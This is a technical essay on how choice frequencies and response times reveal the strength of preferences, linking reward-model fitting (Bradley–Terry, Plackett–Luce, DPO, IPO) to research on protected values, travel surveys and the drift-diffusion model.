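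Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting lists into pairs might help, but whether it does depends on what the annotators provide. Suppose, as in one of their examples, that 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. Call the kinds detailed and brief, and suppose a list contains two detailed answers and one brief one. People are indifferent between the two detailed answers, so they order them at random. The table gives the score difference each method would infer from a large sample.

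| What annotators provide | How developers fit it | Score of detailed minus brief |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between one detailed and one brief answer | Bradley–Terry | 0.41 |
| Favourite of three | Luce's formula | −0.29 |
| Favourite of three | Split into pairs, Bradley–Terry | −0.29 |
| Ranking of three | Split into pairs, Bradley–Terry | 0.41 |
| Ranking of three | Plackett–Luce | 0.69 |

Splitting doesn't help with favourites, because the brief answer still beats each detailed answer by 40 to 30. It does work for full rankings, because 60% of people place both detailed answers above the brief one. The Plackett–Luce model in the last row treats a ranking as two choices, first the best of three and then the better of the remaining two, and applies Luce's formula to each. It gets the direction right but makes the same people's preference look about 70% stronger than the pairs do.

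The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists fitting a Plackett–Luce model and splitting each ranking into pairs as the two standard ways to use rankings. Rankings leave the zero of the reward scale as arbitrary as pairs do, and the margins inferred from them are right only if independence from irrelevant alternatives holds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it recommends ranking partly because it captures how much better one answer is than another and teaches the model an absolute scale. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting rankings into pairs was faster and performed better in practice than fitting Plackett–Luce, although Plackett–Luce can in theory learn from fewer examples when rankings are longer.

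Even a reward model trained only on pairs can rank two answers differently when a third enters the data. Suppose annotators make 100 comparisons of each pair and choose B over R 60 times, R over G 90 times, and B over G 60 times. B beats both of the others, but R has 130 wins in total and B has 120. Since Bradley–Terry scores have to match total wins, R gets the higher score. Without G, B would have come first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows such a reversal in a simulation. With two options, the trained system almost always chose the majority's favourite, but with a third option in the data it almost always chose the other one. The maximal lottery, a method from voting theory, chose the majority's favourite in both cases. It uses the majorities between pairs instead of a score for each option, so it provides no measure of intensity for a single answer.

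*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) keeps a fixed utility for each option but allows a broader range of noise than Plackett–Luce. Its algorithms collect full or partial rankings from a person over repeated queries and use them to order the options by utility, a more modest goal than measuring the distances between them.

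## Preferences so strong that choice frequencies stop measuring them

Even if noise is the same for every pair and other options have no influence, choice frequencies stop measuring intensity when a preference is strong enough. A person with log-odds of 5 picks the better option 99.3% of the time. A person with log-odds of 10 has a preference twice as strong and picks it 99.995% of the time. Over 100 choices, the first person has a 51% chance of never picking the worse option, and the second has a 99.5% chance. An observer who sees the better option chosen all 100 times can't confidently tell which person made the choices.

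This is saturation, and overcoming it by collecting more data can take a very large number of choices. The first person picks the worse option about once in 150 choices, and the second about once in 22,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these exceptions, an observer needs about 450 choices from the first person and 66,000 from the second. Each extra unit of log-odds multiplies the number of choices needed by about 2.7.

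Slips make the problem worse. If both people press the wrong key once in 100 choices, their log-odds fall to 4.1 and 4.6, and the difference between them shrinks from 5 to 0.5. At that error rate, no preference, however strong, could produce log-odds above 4.6.

Whitfill and Slocum give an example from AI training in which annotators compare two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. If annotators reject the worse answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

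The choices are one-sided for different reasons. The spelling error is as easy to notice as the extra dollar on the trip to Paris, while the medical error matters far more, at least to an annotator who recognises it. The model could still be correct if the true frequencies differ very slightly, but detecting that difference would take an impractical 66,000 comparisons of one pair of answers.

### Where finite scores come from

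When every observed choice goes one way, the best-fitting score difference is infinite. Suppose one answer beats another in all 10 comparisons. If the score difference is *d*, the Bradley–Terry model gives this result a probability of

[1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))]¹⁰.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one answer's score exceeds another's by *d*, the probability that it wins all ten of ten comparisons is 28% when *d* is 2, 94% when *d* is 5 and 99.95% when *d* is 10. A larger *d* always makes ten wins more probable, so maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of *d* from these comparisons alone. If the losing answer sometimes beats a third answer, which sometimes beats the winner, the estimates of all three scores are finite.

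Without such comparisons, any finite score comes from something other than the choices. One possibility is a penalty on large differences. Suppose developers subtract *c* × *d*² from the logarithm of the probability above, where *c* is a number they choose. After *n* wins in *n* comparisons, the best difference satisfies

*n* / (1 + exp(*d*)) = 2*cd*.

The left side is the data's upward pull on *d*, which weakens as *d* grows, and the right side is the penalty's downward pull. The table gives the solutions for two penalties.

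| Penalty | 10 wins out of 10 | 100 wins out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (*c* = 1) | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Weak (*c* = 0.01) | 4.7 | 6.6 |

With the same 10 choices, the estimated preference is almost four times as strong under the weak penalty as under the strong one. The estimate also depends on the number of comparisons. Suppose the correctly spelled answer won 100 comparisons out of 100, and the accurate medical answer won 10 out of 10. With the strong penalty, the misspelled answer would score 2.8 points lower than the correctly spelled one, while the dangerous medical answer would score only 1.2 points lower than the accurate one, simply because annotators saw the spelling error more often.

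Subtracting the penalty *c* × *d*² has the same effect as using a prior in which *d* comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.7 for the strong penalty and 7.1 for the weak one.

Without a penalty or prior, the score depends on when training stops. Suppose *d* starts at zero, and each training step raises it by the probability the model assigns to the losing answer. Then *d* reaches about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000. Training for ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the apparent strength of the preference.

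When a dataset has only one comparison per pair, every observed frequency is 0% or 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that a few comparisons can all favor the same answer even if people prefer it only 80% of the time. At that rate, the preferred answer wins all of five comparisons about a third of the time.

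They argue that reward models work in practice partly because training underfits them, so their scores never reach the extremes that would fit the data best. Direct preference optimisation loses this protection because it has no separate reward model. Under the usual training objective, the odds of the AI system writing one answer rather than another are the original model's odds multiplied by exp(*d*/*τ*), where *τ* sets the penalty for straying from the original model. If *d* is infinite, the system should never write the losing answer, whatever *τ* is. Stopping training early reduces this problem, but then the apparent strength of the preference again depends on when training stopped.

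### Lexical preferences

Some preferences may have no limit to their strength. A person has a lexical preference for one good over another if no amount of the second makes up for any loss of the first. The name refers to dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match. A traveller with a lexical preference for safety would take the safer flight however small the difference in safety, and would compare fares only between equally safe flights.

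If safety can take any value in a continuous range, no utility function with finite values can represent this ranking. At each level of safety, a cheap flight must have a higher utility than an expensive one, so the two utilities mark the ends of an interval on the number line. The intervals for different levels can't overlap, because every safer flight must have a higher utility than every less safe one. Each interval contains at least one fraction, so each level of safety would have a fraction of its own. But the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are enough to label every fraction and not enough to label every point in a continuous range, so there are fewer fractions than levels of safety.

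The problem disappears when the options have discrete levels. Suppose safety ratings come in whole stars and no two fares differ by more than £100. A utility function that adds 101 points for each star and subtracts one point for each pound of the fare then produces exactly the same choices as the lexical rule. Any larger number of points per star would also work. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* gives the exact conditions under which a weighted sum reproduces a lexical rule.

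Every real experiment has a smallest difference in safety and a largest difference in price. Someone who always takes the safer flight might value a safety star at £101, at £1 million or above any sum of money, and would make the same choices in each case.

### Sacred and protected values

Psychologists have studied people who say they would never make certain trade-offs. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. Protected values are similar, in that a person who holds one thinks no benefit could justify violating it.

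*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) explains protected values as absolute rules about actions, not about their consequences. Modeling such a value as an infinite utility therefore misdescribes what many people believe. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reviews evidence for this account. People who hold a protected value for forests are less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. If each forest had enormous value to them, they should be more eager to save the larger number. They also think it wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing, which a very large utility for forests would not predict either.

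People may also refuse a trade-off because of how accepting it would look. Tetlock and colleagues asked 228 people to judge a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.4 when the director chose the other needs and 2.5 when he saved the boy. Outrage was also higher when he found the decision difficult and thought about it for a long time (4.5) than when he decided quickly (3.2). When he had to choose which of two children would get the only available liver, people were less outraged if he took his time.

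Someone who knows that others will judge them in this way has a reason to refuse quickly, whatever the strength of their preference. When choices all go one way, a fast response therefore does not necessarily indicate a strong preference. Tetlock and colleagues also note that a community's declared values are not revealed preferences, and that its members' choices may contradict them. Tetlock (2003) writes in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values.

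### Whether refusals survive probing

Baron and Leshner tested how firmly people hold protected values. They first asked 50 students about 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or dumping a factory's waste in a river. On average, the students called 57% of the acts unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. When asked to think of benefits that would justify these acts, they thought of some in 53% of cases but withdrew only about 10% of their refusals.

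The effect was larger in a later experiment. Some participants had to think of counterexamples for half of the items, and the share of those items that they protected fell from 48% to 34%. For the other items, the share hardly changed (46% to 47%). In another experiment, the overall fall from 57% to 54% was not statistically significant. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". Some refusals were clearly not absolute, but this description seems a little too strong, since participants kept to most of their refusals when challenged.

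Reducing the risk of harm weakened refusals much more. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, drive a wild plant to extinction. In some cases, participants said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or not even then. The table shows how often people approved it when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | Approval with a protected value | Approval without one |
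|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

If avoiding extinction mattered infinitely more than cheap wheat, even a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction should be too much. One explanation for why people accept it is that they treat such small chances as zero. Baron and Leshner tested this in another experiment that also varied how many times the harm would occur, from 1 to 125. People approved less often as the number rose, and this effect was no weaker for protected values than for others. So people who call a value absolute often seem to have a violation of a certain size in mind.

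### Travellers who never trade

One-sided choices are also common where no moral principle is at stake. In *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, Hess, Rose and Polak (2010) examined the Danish choices between two routes that Hess and Rose later used to study noise. Of the participants, 15.9% always chose the cheaper route and 5.7% always chose the faster one.

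If a faster route saves a traveller half an hour and costs 20 kroner more, taking it suggests that an hour is worth at least 40 kroner to them. If a traveller always takes the faster route, at prices of up to 100 kroner per hour saved, their choices set a lower limit on how much they value an hour but no upper limit, so the value could be 101 kroner or 1,000.

Hess and colleagues found that the estimated value of an hour rose from 38 kroner to 56 when they excluded people who always took the cheaper route, and fell to 28 when they excluded those who always took the faster one. Excluding either group would bias the estimate if its members really had strong preferences, but keeping them would bias it if they were not paying attention.

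Hess and colleagues give three possible explanations for one-sided choices: a very strong preference, a shortcut taken out of boredom or confusion, and a protest. In a survey in South Yorkshire, 46 of 99 car users chose the car over a planned tram in all 12 questions. Many participants had complained about noise from the tram's construction, so some may have been protesting against the project. Researchers generally cannot tell these explanations apart without more information from the participants. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* reaches the same conclusion about medical choices.

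Chance can also produce answers that look lexical. Rouwendal and Blaeij show in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis* that the ordinary logit model predicts some of them. For example, a traveller who chooses the cheaper route 80% of the time has a 17% chance of choosing it in all of eight questions, and one who chooses it 90% of the time has a 43% chance.

*Lexicographic answering in travel choice* (Killi, Nossum and Veisten, 2007) used more evidence, because its three Norwegian surveys also asked people what mattered to them. Between 21% and 41% of participants chose by a single attribute throughout a block of six or nine questions. But only 8% chose by travel time in all three blocks of one survey, and only 6% chose by price in all three blocks of another. A lexical preference should persist across blocks, so most of the people who chose by a single attribute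 in one block probably did not have one.

Many of the people who gave one-attribute answers did seem to have strong preferences. In the survey of car commuters, 77% of the one-attribute answers came from people who had already rated the range of that attribute "very important", a rating given by 42% of other participants. People with higher incomes were more likely to always choose the fastest trip. If tired people had been taking shortcuts, one-attribute answers would have become more common towards the end of the surveys, but they did not. Killi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was strong preferences combined with too narrow a range of times and prices, usually within 25% of a person's normal trip. They can't rule out that some people simplified the choices, especially in the first block.

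Simplification may matter more in harder tasks. In *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods*, participants thought aloud while comparing states of mental well-being, and six considered only the attributes that mattered most to them. *Exploring how individuals complete the choice tasks in a discrete choice experiment* cites research suggesting that people with less education or health literacy may be especially likely to take such shortcuts. If so, an observer who mistakes these shortcuts for strong preferences will overestimate how much these people care about the attribute they focused on.

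### Building a chain of options

One way to measure a large difference is to divide it into smaller ones. Suppose two answers differ by 10 units of log-odds, and four other answers divide the gap into five steps of 2. In each neighbouring pair, the better answer wins 88% of the time. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the five estimated log-odds should add up to about 10, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4. These 500 comparisons give a usable estimate, whereas 66,000 direct comparisons of the original two answers might include only a few wins for the worse one.

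For the medical question, the chain could run from accurate advice through answers with increasingly serious errors to the dangerous answer. It could also include the accurate answer with a spelling error. If annotators prefer the misspelled answer to the dangerous one, the medical error must be the larger fault, because the misspelled answer ranks between the accurate and dangerous ones. Choices along the rest of the chain would be used to estimate how much larger it is.

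Adding up log-odds along a chain of options gives the right total only if noise is the same size at every step, but neighbouring options are often unusually easy to compare. Consider 101 trips to Paris, each with one dollar more than the last. If travellers take the extra dollar 99% of the time, the 100 steps add up to log-odds of 460. But adding $100 to the trip to Paris might raise the share of travellers who choose it over Rome only from 50% to 60%, an increase of 0.4 in log-odds. An observer can't check the total directly, because people almost always choose the same end of the chain, but can check shorter stretches. If two consecutive steps each have log-odds of 2, people should choose the last option over the first 98% of the time.

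A chain would not help with a truly lexical preference. However small the steps in safety were, the safer flight would win every time.

### Offering smaller doses

Baron and Leshner suggest asking about small amounts or low probabilities of harm and extrapolating to larger ones, an idea they credit to Thomas Schelling. Suppose someone says no sum could compensate for a death, but would accept an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of dying for £50 and not for £20. If the compensation they require is proportional to the risk, they value preventing one death at between £2 million and £5 million.

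This produces a finite number even when a direct question produces a refusal, but it assumes that people weigh risk in proportion to its size. In the wheat survey, people without a protected value still approved in 34% of cases after the risk had risen a million-fold, which suggests that many were not doing so. Baron and Leshner also leave open whether people would accept the extrapolation, and someone who objects to the act itself could reasonably reject it as irrelevant.

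In travel surveys, researchers can instead offer larger savings in time or money. Killi and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that this makes more people trade, but Hess and colleagues warn that very large incentives make the choices unrealistic.

### Using a bounded objective

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a training method, identity preference optimisation, that avoids infinite differences in score by using choice frequencies directly instead of converting them to log-odds. If there are only two answers and each is drawn equally often for the training data, the difference in score is *p* − ½, where *p* is how frequently people choose the better one, so the difference can never exceed ½.

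The penalty for straying from the original model therefore still limits how far the trained system moves. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write either answer and people always chose the same one. The trained system writes the rejected answer 0.7% of the time when *τ* is 0.1 and 27% of the time when *τ* is 0.5. With log-odds, it would never write the rejected answer at either value.

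This makes training more stable, but it does not measure strong preferences. Log-odds of 5 and 10 become differences of 0.493 and 0.49995, which are practically equal, so the method can't separate the spelling error from the dangerous advice either. Whitfill and Slocum list it among the methods that learn only from rankings, so their impossibility result applies to it too.

Later work has moved further from individual scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of preference learning, describes Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two players and can handle circular preferences. The objective in Nash learning is based on how often one system's answers beat another's, so a small but reliable improvement can still count as much as a vital one. Whitfill and Slocum instead propose asking annotators how much they would pay for each improvement.

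## How response times reveal strength of preference

Two people who always make the same choice may still differ in how long they take to make it. Psychologists have known for more than a century that people take longer to compare things that are similar, such as two lines of nearly equal length or two numbers that are close together. In 1937, Dashiell found the same pattern when people chose between colours by taste alone. Benkert and colleagues also cite studies from outside the laboratory, in which journal editors took longer over borderline papers and the time eBay sellers took to answer an offer depended on how much they valued it.

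This pattern looks odd to an economist, because people spend the most time on decisions where they have the least to gain. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues favour the explanation that people have to discover their own preferences, and that it takes longer to discover indifference than to recognise a clear preference.

If a stronger preference always produced a faster choice, an observer could use response times to rank options that a person had never compared. Suppose a traveller chooses Cardiff over Bangkok slowly and Cardiff over Amsterdam quickly. The preference for Cardiff must then be stronger over Amsterdam than over Bangkok, so the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam. Ian Krajbich, Bastiaan Oud and Ernst Fehr made this argument in 2014. But real choices and response times vary from one occasion to the next, so an observer needs to know which times to compare.

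### Which option a person prefers

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues start from a random-utility model and assume that a larger momentary difference in value leads to a faster choice. The observer doesn't need to know how much faster, or anything about the shape of the noise. The only other substantive assumption is that this relationship is the same for both options.

Under these assumptions, *x* has the higher average utility if, for every time limit *t*,

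*P*(*x* chosen within *t*) ≥ *P*(*y* chosen within *t*),

with a strict inequality for at least one *t*. To see why, suppose that the person decides within five seconds whenever the momentary difference exceeds 3 units in either direction. If they choose *x* within five seconds more often than *y*, advantages of more than 3 units for *x* must be more common than advantages of more than 3 units for *y*. The observer doesn't know that five seconds corresponds to 3 units, but this doesn't matter if the inequality holds at every time limit, because it then holds for every size of advantage. The average difference must favour *x*.

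Consider again the commuter who cycles on 80 days out of 100, when cycling is better by 1 unit, and takes the bus on the 20 wet days, when the bus is better by 9. Suppose the decision takes ten seconds on a dry day and two seconds on a wet one. All 20 choices made within five seconds are for the bus, so the condition fails for cycling. It also fails for the bus, because cycling leads by 80 to 20 once all the choices are counted. The response times therefore prevent the mistaken conclusion that cycling is better on average, but they don't establish that the bus is.

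Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with a probability of 1 in 20. The person's attitude to risk varies evenly over a range, so they take the certain payment 60% of the time, even though the lottery has the higher average utility. Roughly the fastest fifth of all choices would go to the lottery, so an observer who saw the response times would have reason not to infer a preference for the certain payment.

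If a person chooses *x* and *y* equally often, the condition requires choices of *y* to be slower than choices of *x*. The more often the person chooses *x* over *y*, the easier the condition is to meet, and it can hold even if choices of *y* are somewhat faster. Someone who believes in the Bradley–Terry model loses nothing by using the condition, because when the noise is symmetric, the preferred option always meets it given enough data.

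The main practical drawback is that the observer has to record many choices by the same person between the same two options. Benkert and colleagues report that, in food-choice data that Clithero published in 2018, slightly more than 60% of the variable choices revealed a preference in this way. In a later study, Alós-Ferrer, Michele Garagnani and Fehr applied the condition to choices that violate stochastic transitivity. A sizeable fraction of these choices revealed intransitive preferences, which noise around a stable ranking could not explain.

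The link between response time and strength of preference may also differ between options. For instance, a person might press a "yes" key faster than a "no" key even when the preference is equally strong. Benkert and colleagues show that an observer can correct for this difference if they know its size, and can otherwise require a larger lead at every time limit.

### Which of two preferences is stronger

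If noise is symmetric, choice frequencies are enough to show which option a person prefers, and response times can then be used to rank the strengths of different preferences. Suppose a traveller picks Cardiff over Amsterdam in 90 of 100 comparisons, and Bangkok over Amsterdam in 60 of another 100. The ranking uses the time by which the preferred city has won half of *all* the comparisons in each set. For Cardiff, this is the time of its fiftieth-fastest choice, say two seconds. For Bangkok, it is also the time of the fiftieth-fastest choice, say five seconds.

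The momentary difference exceeds its median in half of all comparisons, and these are the fastest choices of the preferred city. The fiftieth-fastest choice therefore has a momentary difference equal to the median, which is also the average when noise is symmetric. That choice takes two seconds for Cardiff over Amsterdam and five seconds for Bangkok over Amsterdam, so the preference for Cardiff is stronger. Comparing average times would not be reliable, because the average mixes strong and weak momentary differences in proportions that depend on how often each city wins.

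If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the observer can use response times to predict exact choice frequencies. In the example, five seconds corresponds to Bangkok's average advantage over Amsterdam. Suppose the traveller chose Cardiff over Amsterdam within five seconds in 80 of the 100 comparisons. In those 80, Cardiff's momentary advantage over Amsterdam was larger than Bangkok's average advantage over Amsterdam. With identical noise, this happens exactly as often as Cardiff is chosen over Bangkok, so the observer can predict a frequency of 80% for that unseen pair. The observer does not have to assume that the noise is normal or logistic.

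The ranking of strengths has predicted choices well. Using Clithero's data, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues predicted which option people would choose in pairs left out of the analysis. Benkert and colleagues report that about 80% of these predictions were correct, compared with 74% for a conventional logit model. They also cite experiments on risky choices in which the method outperformed several models built specifically for such choices.

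Unlike ranking strengths of preference by choice frequency, ranking them by response time works even if the size of the noise differs between pairs. But the link between strength and time must be the same for every pair, which is doubtful when some pairs are easier to compare. People quickly choose a trip to Paris with an extra dollar over the same trip without it. An observer using this method would conclude that they care a great deal about a dollar. Similarly, annotators will probably reject a misspelled answer faster than one containing a dangerous medical error, which they have to read and understand. If the observer knows how much faster people choose in one pair than in another at the same strength of preference, Benkert and colleagues' correction for unequal links also works here.

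### What an unknown link leaves open

How much an observer can learn from times depends on what they are willing to assume about the link. Benkert and colleagues prove a general result about this, which amounts to a recipe:

1. Pick one link that might be right, and use it to convert every choice and its time into a strength. This gives a provisional distribution of strengths.
2. If another link is the true one, the true distribution is the provisional one with its scale stretched in some places and squeezed in others.
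3. If a property of the provisional distribution survives every stretching that the admissible links could require, it is true whichever of them is correct. The data then detect the property.

For example, suppose a person chooses *x* 60 times, always in about four seconds, and *y* 40 times, always in about two. If strength of preference equals 1 divided by the time, the average difference is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.05, in favour of *y*. If strength equals 10 minus the time, the average difference is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = 0.4, in favour of *x*. Under both of these links between time and strength, faster choices reflect stronger preferences, and both fit the data perfectly, so the data do not determine which option is better on average. If the person had taken two seconds to choose *x* and four to choose *y*, the average would have favoured *x* under every admissible link.

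The table applies this reasoning to several questions. In each case the observer assumes at least that stronger preferences are faster.

| Question | What else the observer must assume about the link |
|---|---|
| Does *x* have the higher average utility? | The same for both options, and *x* leads at every time limit |
| Is one median difference larger than another? | The same for both pairs |
| Does one group favour *x* more than another at every level of strength? | The same for both groups |
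| How many times larger is one average difference than another? | Known except for its unit, and the same for both pairs |
| How large is a difference in given units? | Known completely |

The last two rows show why response times alone do not produce cardinal utility. In the example, the preference behind a two-second choice is twice as strong as the preference behind a four-second choice under the first link, but only a third stronger under the second. If we know only that stronger preferences produce faster choices, any increasing transformation of the strengths fits the times equally well, so the strengths are only ordinal. Data from a single pair also cannot test whether stronger preferences produce faster choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, with only two options, any pattern of choices and times can be reproduced by some distribution of noise.

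The third row is useful for surveys, where researchers have one answer from each of many people. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) use response times to compare the preferences of groups. Benkert and colleagues examined whether extra income adds less happiness the more income people already have. Earlier studies could not test this, because reported happiness might level off with income due to how people report it rather than how happy they are. Response times made the hypothesis testable, and the data did not reject it, which is weaker than confirming it.

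### The drift-diffusion model

To infer the strength of a preference from response times, an observer needs a theory that specifies how the two are related. The most widely used is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, evidence starts at zero and moves up or down as the person considers the options. The person chooses *x* if the evidence reaches an upper boundary at *b*, and *y* if it reaches a lower boundary at −*b*.

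Evidence moves at an average speed *v*, called the drift, which economists usually take to be proportional to the utility difference. It also fluctuates randomly, and the diffusion noise *s* is the standard deviation of the change in evidence over one second. When the drift is large, evidence goes almost straight to the upper boundary, but when the drift is near zero, it fluctuates for a long time and may end at either boundary.

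The choice frequency follows from a short calculation. Let *Z* be the evidence so far and *P* the probability of choosing *x*. The quantity exp(−2*vZ*/*s*²) stays the same on average as evidence accumulates, because the effects of drift and noise on it cancel. It starts at 1, so its average when the decision is made must also be 1:

*P* exp(−2*bv*/*s*²) + (1 − *P*) exp(2*bv*/*s*²) = 1.

Solving for the odds *P*/(1 − *P*) gives exp(2*bv*/*s*²), and therefore

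log-odds of *x* over *y* = 2*bv*/*s*².

The mean decision time comes from working out the average final evidence in two ways. Evidence rises by *v* per second, so on average it ends at *v* times the mean decision time. It also ends at *b* with probability *P* and at −*b* otherwise, which averages *b*(2*P* − 1). Setting the two equal gives

mean decision time = (*b*/*v*) tanh(*bv*/*s*²).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. When the person is indifferent, *v* is zero and the mean decision time is *b*²/*s*².

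An observer who ignores response times has only the first formula, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If *v* equals *c* times the utility difference, the log-odds equal the utility difference divided by the noise scale *k* = *s*²/(2*bc*). So *k* depends on the boundary *b* as well as the noise *s*, and a person who requires more evidence before answering will seem, from choices alone, to have stronger preferences.

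Response times let the observer separate *v* from *b*. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) show that if each choice of *x* counts as 1 and each choice of *y* as −1, the mean choice divided by the mean decision time equals *v*/*b*. Suppose someone picks curry over pasta 73% of the time and takes 3.7 seconds on average to decide. The log-odds are 1, so with *s* set to 1, *bv* is 0.5. The mean choice is 0.46, and dividing it by 3.7 gives a *v*/*b* of 0.125. Multiplying *bv* by *v*/*b* gives *v*² = 0.0625, so *v* is 0.25 and *b* is 2.

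Setting *s* to 1 is again a convention. Doubling *v*, *b* and *s* together changes neither the choices nor the times, so the observer learns *v* and *b* only relative to the noise. This is enough to compare one person's utility differences, as long as *s* and the factor *c* stay constant. Comparing utility differences between people requires assuming that *s* and *c* are the same for everyone.

### After choices saturate

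The drift-diffusion model offers a possible way around the problem of one-sided choices. The table uses a boundary of 2, a diffusion noise of 1 and a non-decision time of 0.4 seconds, spent reading the question and pressing the key.

| Drift | Log-odds | Choices of the better option | Mean decision time | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 4.00 s | 4.40 s |
| 0.25 | 1 | 73% | 3.70 s | 4.10 s |
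| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 s | 3.45 s |
| 1.25 | 5 | 99.3% | 1.58 s | 1.98 s |
| 2.5 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.80 s | 1.20 s |
| 5 | 20 | Almost 100% | 0.40 s | 0.80 s |
| 10 | 40 | Almost 100% | 0.20 s | 0.60 s |

Choice frequencies barely change after the fourth row, but the decision time keeps halving each time the drift doubles. An observer who only counts the rare choices of the less preferred option needs about 450 choices to tell log-odds of 5 from log-odds of 10. With response times, about 20 choices at each strength would usually be enough, if the boundary, noise and non-decision time are the same in both cases.

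The observer also needs to know the boundary. When someone always chooses *x*, the mean choice is 1, so the observer can infer *v*/*b* from the response times but can no longer infer *bv* from the choices. The observer has to estimate the boundary from other pairs, where the person does not always choose the same option, and assume that the person requires the same amount of evidence for both kinds of decision.

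Response times eventually saturate too, because no response can be faster than the non-decision time. Near this floor, small errors in the assumed non-decision time have a large effect on the estimated drift. If an observer assumes 0.5 seconds when the true value is 0.4, the estimate in the last row doubles from 10 to 20. In the row with a drift of 1.25, the same error raises the estimate by only about 7%. Response times therefore extend the range of preference strengths that an observer can measure, but only up to a limit.

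### Testing the model

In the simplest version of the model, a slow choice is as likely to favour the better option as a fast one, but people's slower choices are often less reliable. According to *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), the simple model also predicts response times that are too long when the options are close in value. The paper develops a version in which the person does not know in advance how far apart the options are in value. If the evidence is still near zero after a long time, the options are probably about equally good and there is little point in thinking further, so the best policy is to lower the boundary as time passes.

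If the boundary *b*(*t*) changes over time, the log-odds among choices made at time *t* are 2*b*(*t*)*v*/*s*². A falling boundary therefore makes slow choices closer to 50–50, as in the data. But it also makes the model more flexible, perhaps enough to fit any data.

*Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition that choices and response times satisfy if and only if some drift-diffusion model could have produced them. Echenique and colleagues explain that the observer first works out the drift and the boundary from the data. These imply a distribution of response times, which must match the observed one. A statistical test then shows whether any mismatch is larger than chance would produce. Passing the test would support the model's account of one pair of options, but not the assumption that drift is proportional to the utility difference.

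Another common extension lets evidence start at a random point between the boundaries, which can explain why people's errors are sometimes faster than their correct answers. Echenique and colleagues prove that the ratio of mean choice to mean decision time still equals *v*/*b*, as long as the starting point averages zero. The observer doesn't need to know how the starting points vary.

### Recovering preferences from times alone

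A demanding test of response times is to estimate people's preferences from the times alone and check whether they match the preferences shown by their choices. In *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008) tried this with 712 people in three studies. Each person answered 27 questions, such as whether they would prefer $54 today or $55 in 117 days. People should answer most slowly when their discount rate, which measures impatience, makes the two options about equally attractive.

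The discount rates estimated from response times had a correlation of 0.97 with those estimated from choices, but this was based on only three pairs of estimates, one per study. When Chabris and colleagues estimated separate rates for small, medium and large rewards, the correlation across the nine pairs was 0.82. Better evidence is that the two sets of rates predicted other people's choices almost equally well. With estimates from samples of 75 people, the predictions were right 83% to 84% of the time using response times and 83% to 85% using choices.

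Response times recovered the precision of choices, which corresponds to 1/*k*, less well. Across the three studies, the precision estimated from times correlated at −0.66 with the precision estimated from choices. The correlation was 0.94 with the rewards split by size, but every choice-based estimate was then 1.3 to 2.2 times the time-based one. The two methods therefore agreed better on which delayed rewards were worth waiting for than on how sharply people distinguished between rewards. The times were also too noisy to produce estimates for individuals.

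Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, did attempt individual estimates, using four datasets:

| Task | People | Choices per person | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble or certain amount, adapted to earlier answers | 61 | 30 | None |
| Gamble or certain amount, fixed questions | 39 | 276 | None |
| $25 now or a larger sum in 7 to 200 days | 41 | 216 | 3 seconds |
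| Two ways of dividing money with a stranger | 30 | 120 | 10 seconds |

They used all of each person's choices to estimate one number per type of preference. For gambles, it was loss aversion, meaning how heavily a loss counts relative to an equal gain. For delayed payments, it was the discount rate. The division task gave two numbers, one for how much people dislike having less than the stranger and one for how much they dislike having more.

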